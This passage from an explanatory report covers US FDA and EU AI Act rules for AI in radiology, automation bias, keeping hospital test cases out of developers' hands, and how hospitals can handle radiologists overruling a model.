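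The test cases should stay inside the hospital. If the developer gets them, it may train a later version on them, and that version's test score will then be a poor measure of how it performs on new patients. Adding cases from errors found in the monthly audits keeps the test relevant, but the original cases should remain so that scores can be compared over time.

### What the FDA requires

Software that analyses a medical image for a medical purpose is a device under US law, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirmed this in January. Software that advises doctors is exempt only if it meets four conditions, one of which is that it does not process or analyse medical images. A model that drafts reports from X-rays is therefore regulated even if a radiologist checks every draft. The guidance is not binding, but it interprets a binding statute.

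Software that works only from text faces fewer restrictions. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a diagnostic recommendation may now be exempt. The program never receives the image, so it will repeat any misreading in the findings, perhaps in more confident language.

The agency's reasoning is based partly on automation bias. It distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because no advice appeared. It also says that urgency makes the bias worse, though the experiment with pathologists only partly supported this.

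The FDA has no special rules for generative devices, and the government says the agency had authorised none by September 2026. But Innolitics describes a narrow language-model function, made by UpDoc, that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two accounts may be compatible, because Innolitics says a fixed protocol operates behind UpDoc's conversational interface.

The FDA took comments on its August 2026 discussion paper until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy, according to the agency's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed several years later.

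The paper's ideas resemble the procedure above. Manufacturers would first test a device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in more realistic settings. After release, they might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of the device's output and watch for declining performance. Innolitics' summary of the benchmarks covers premature closure, automation bias, false confidence, and whether answers stay the same when a question is repeated or reworded. It mentions no test with a missing or swapped image, so a hospital would still need to run that test itself.

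The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, but companies pay it to help them obtain clearance. Lenz notes that the FDA has said similar things before and has been reluctant to act on them. If it acted this time, the first hospitals to use a device would take on more of the risk, and their audits would matter more.

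### What the EU requires, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The earlier date of 2 December 2027 applies to a separate list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

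When the duties begin, manufacturers will have to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can guard against automation bias. Hospitals will have to monitor the systems they use and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short to study missed cancers, so a hospital that wants to learn from them should keep its records longer.

A system on the market before August 2028 is exempt from the Act until its design changes significantly, so a major model update could end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, which may affect some public hospitals.

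Organisations that use AI already have a duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. Medical device law also still applies. Team-NB, the association of the bodies that certify devices, expects a single assessment to cover both sets of rules.

The 2028 date may not last, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned in September that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act altogether (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026).

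### Who answers for a disagreement

Neither the FDA's guidance nor the EU's dates settle who is to blame when a radiologist overrules a correct model or follows a wrong one. Radiologists seem to worry about being blamed for overruling a correct model, since those in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment were less willing to overrule a false "abnormal" result when it would stay on file.

A hospital can reduce this pressure without deleting the model's result. Its policy could state that overruling the model is part of the radiologist's job, and its software could let the radiologist record a brief reason, such as "skin fold, not pneumothorax". The audit should count how often radiologists were right to overrule the model, as well as how often they were wrong. Otherwise, the hospital will examine only the disagreements that led to complaints, and radiologists will learn that it is safer for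 them to agree with the model, even when disagreeing would be better for the patient.
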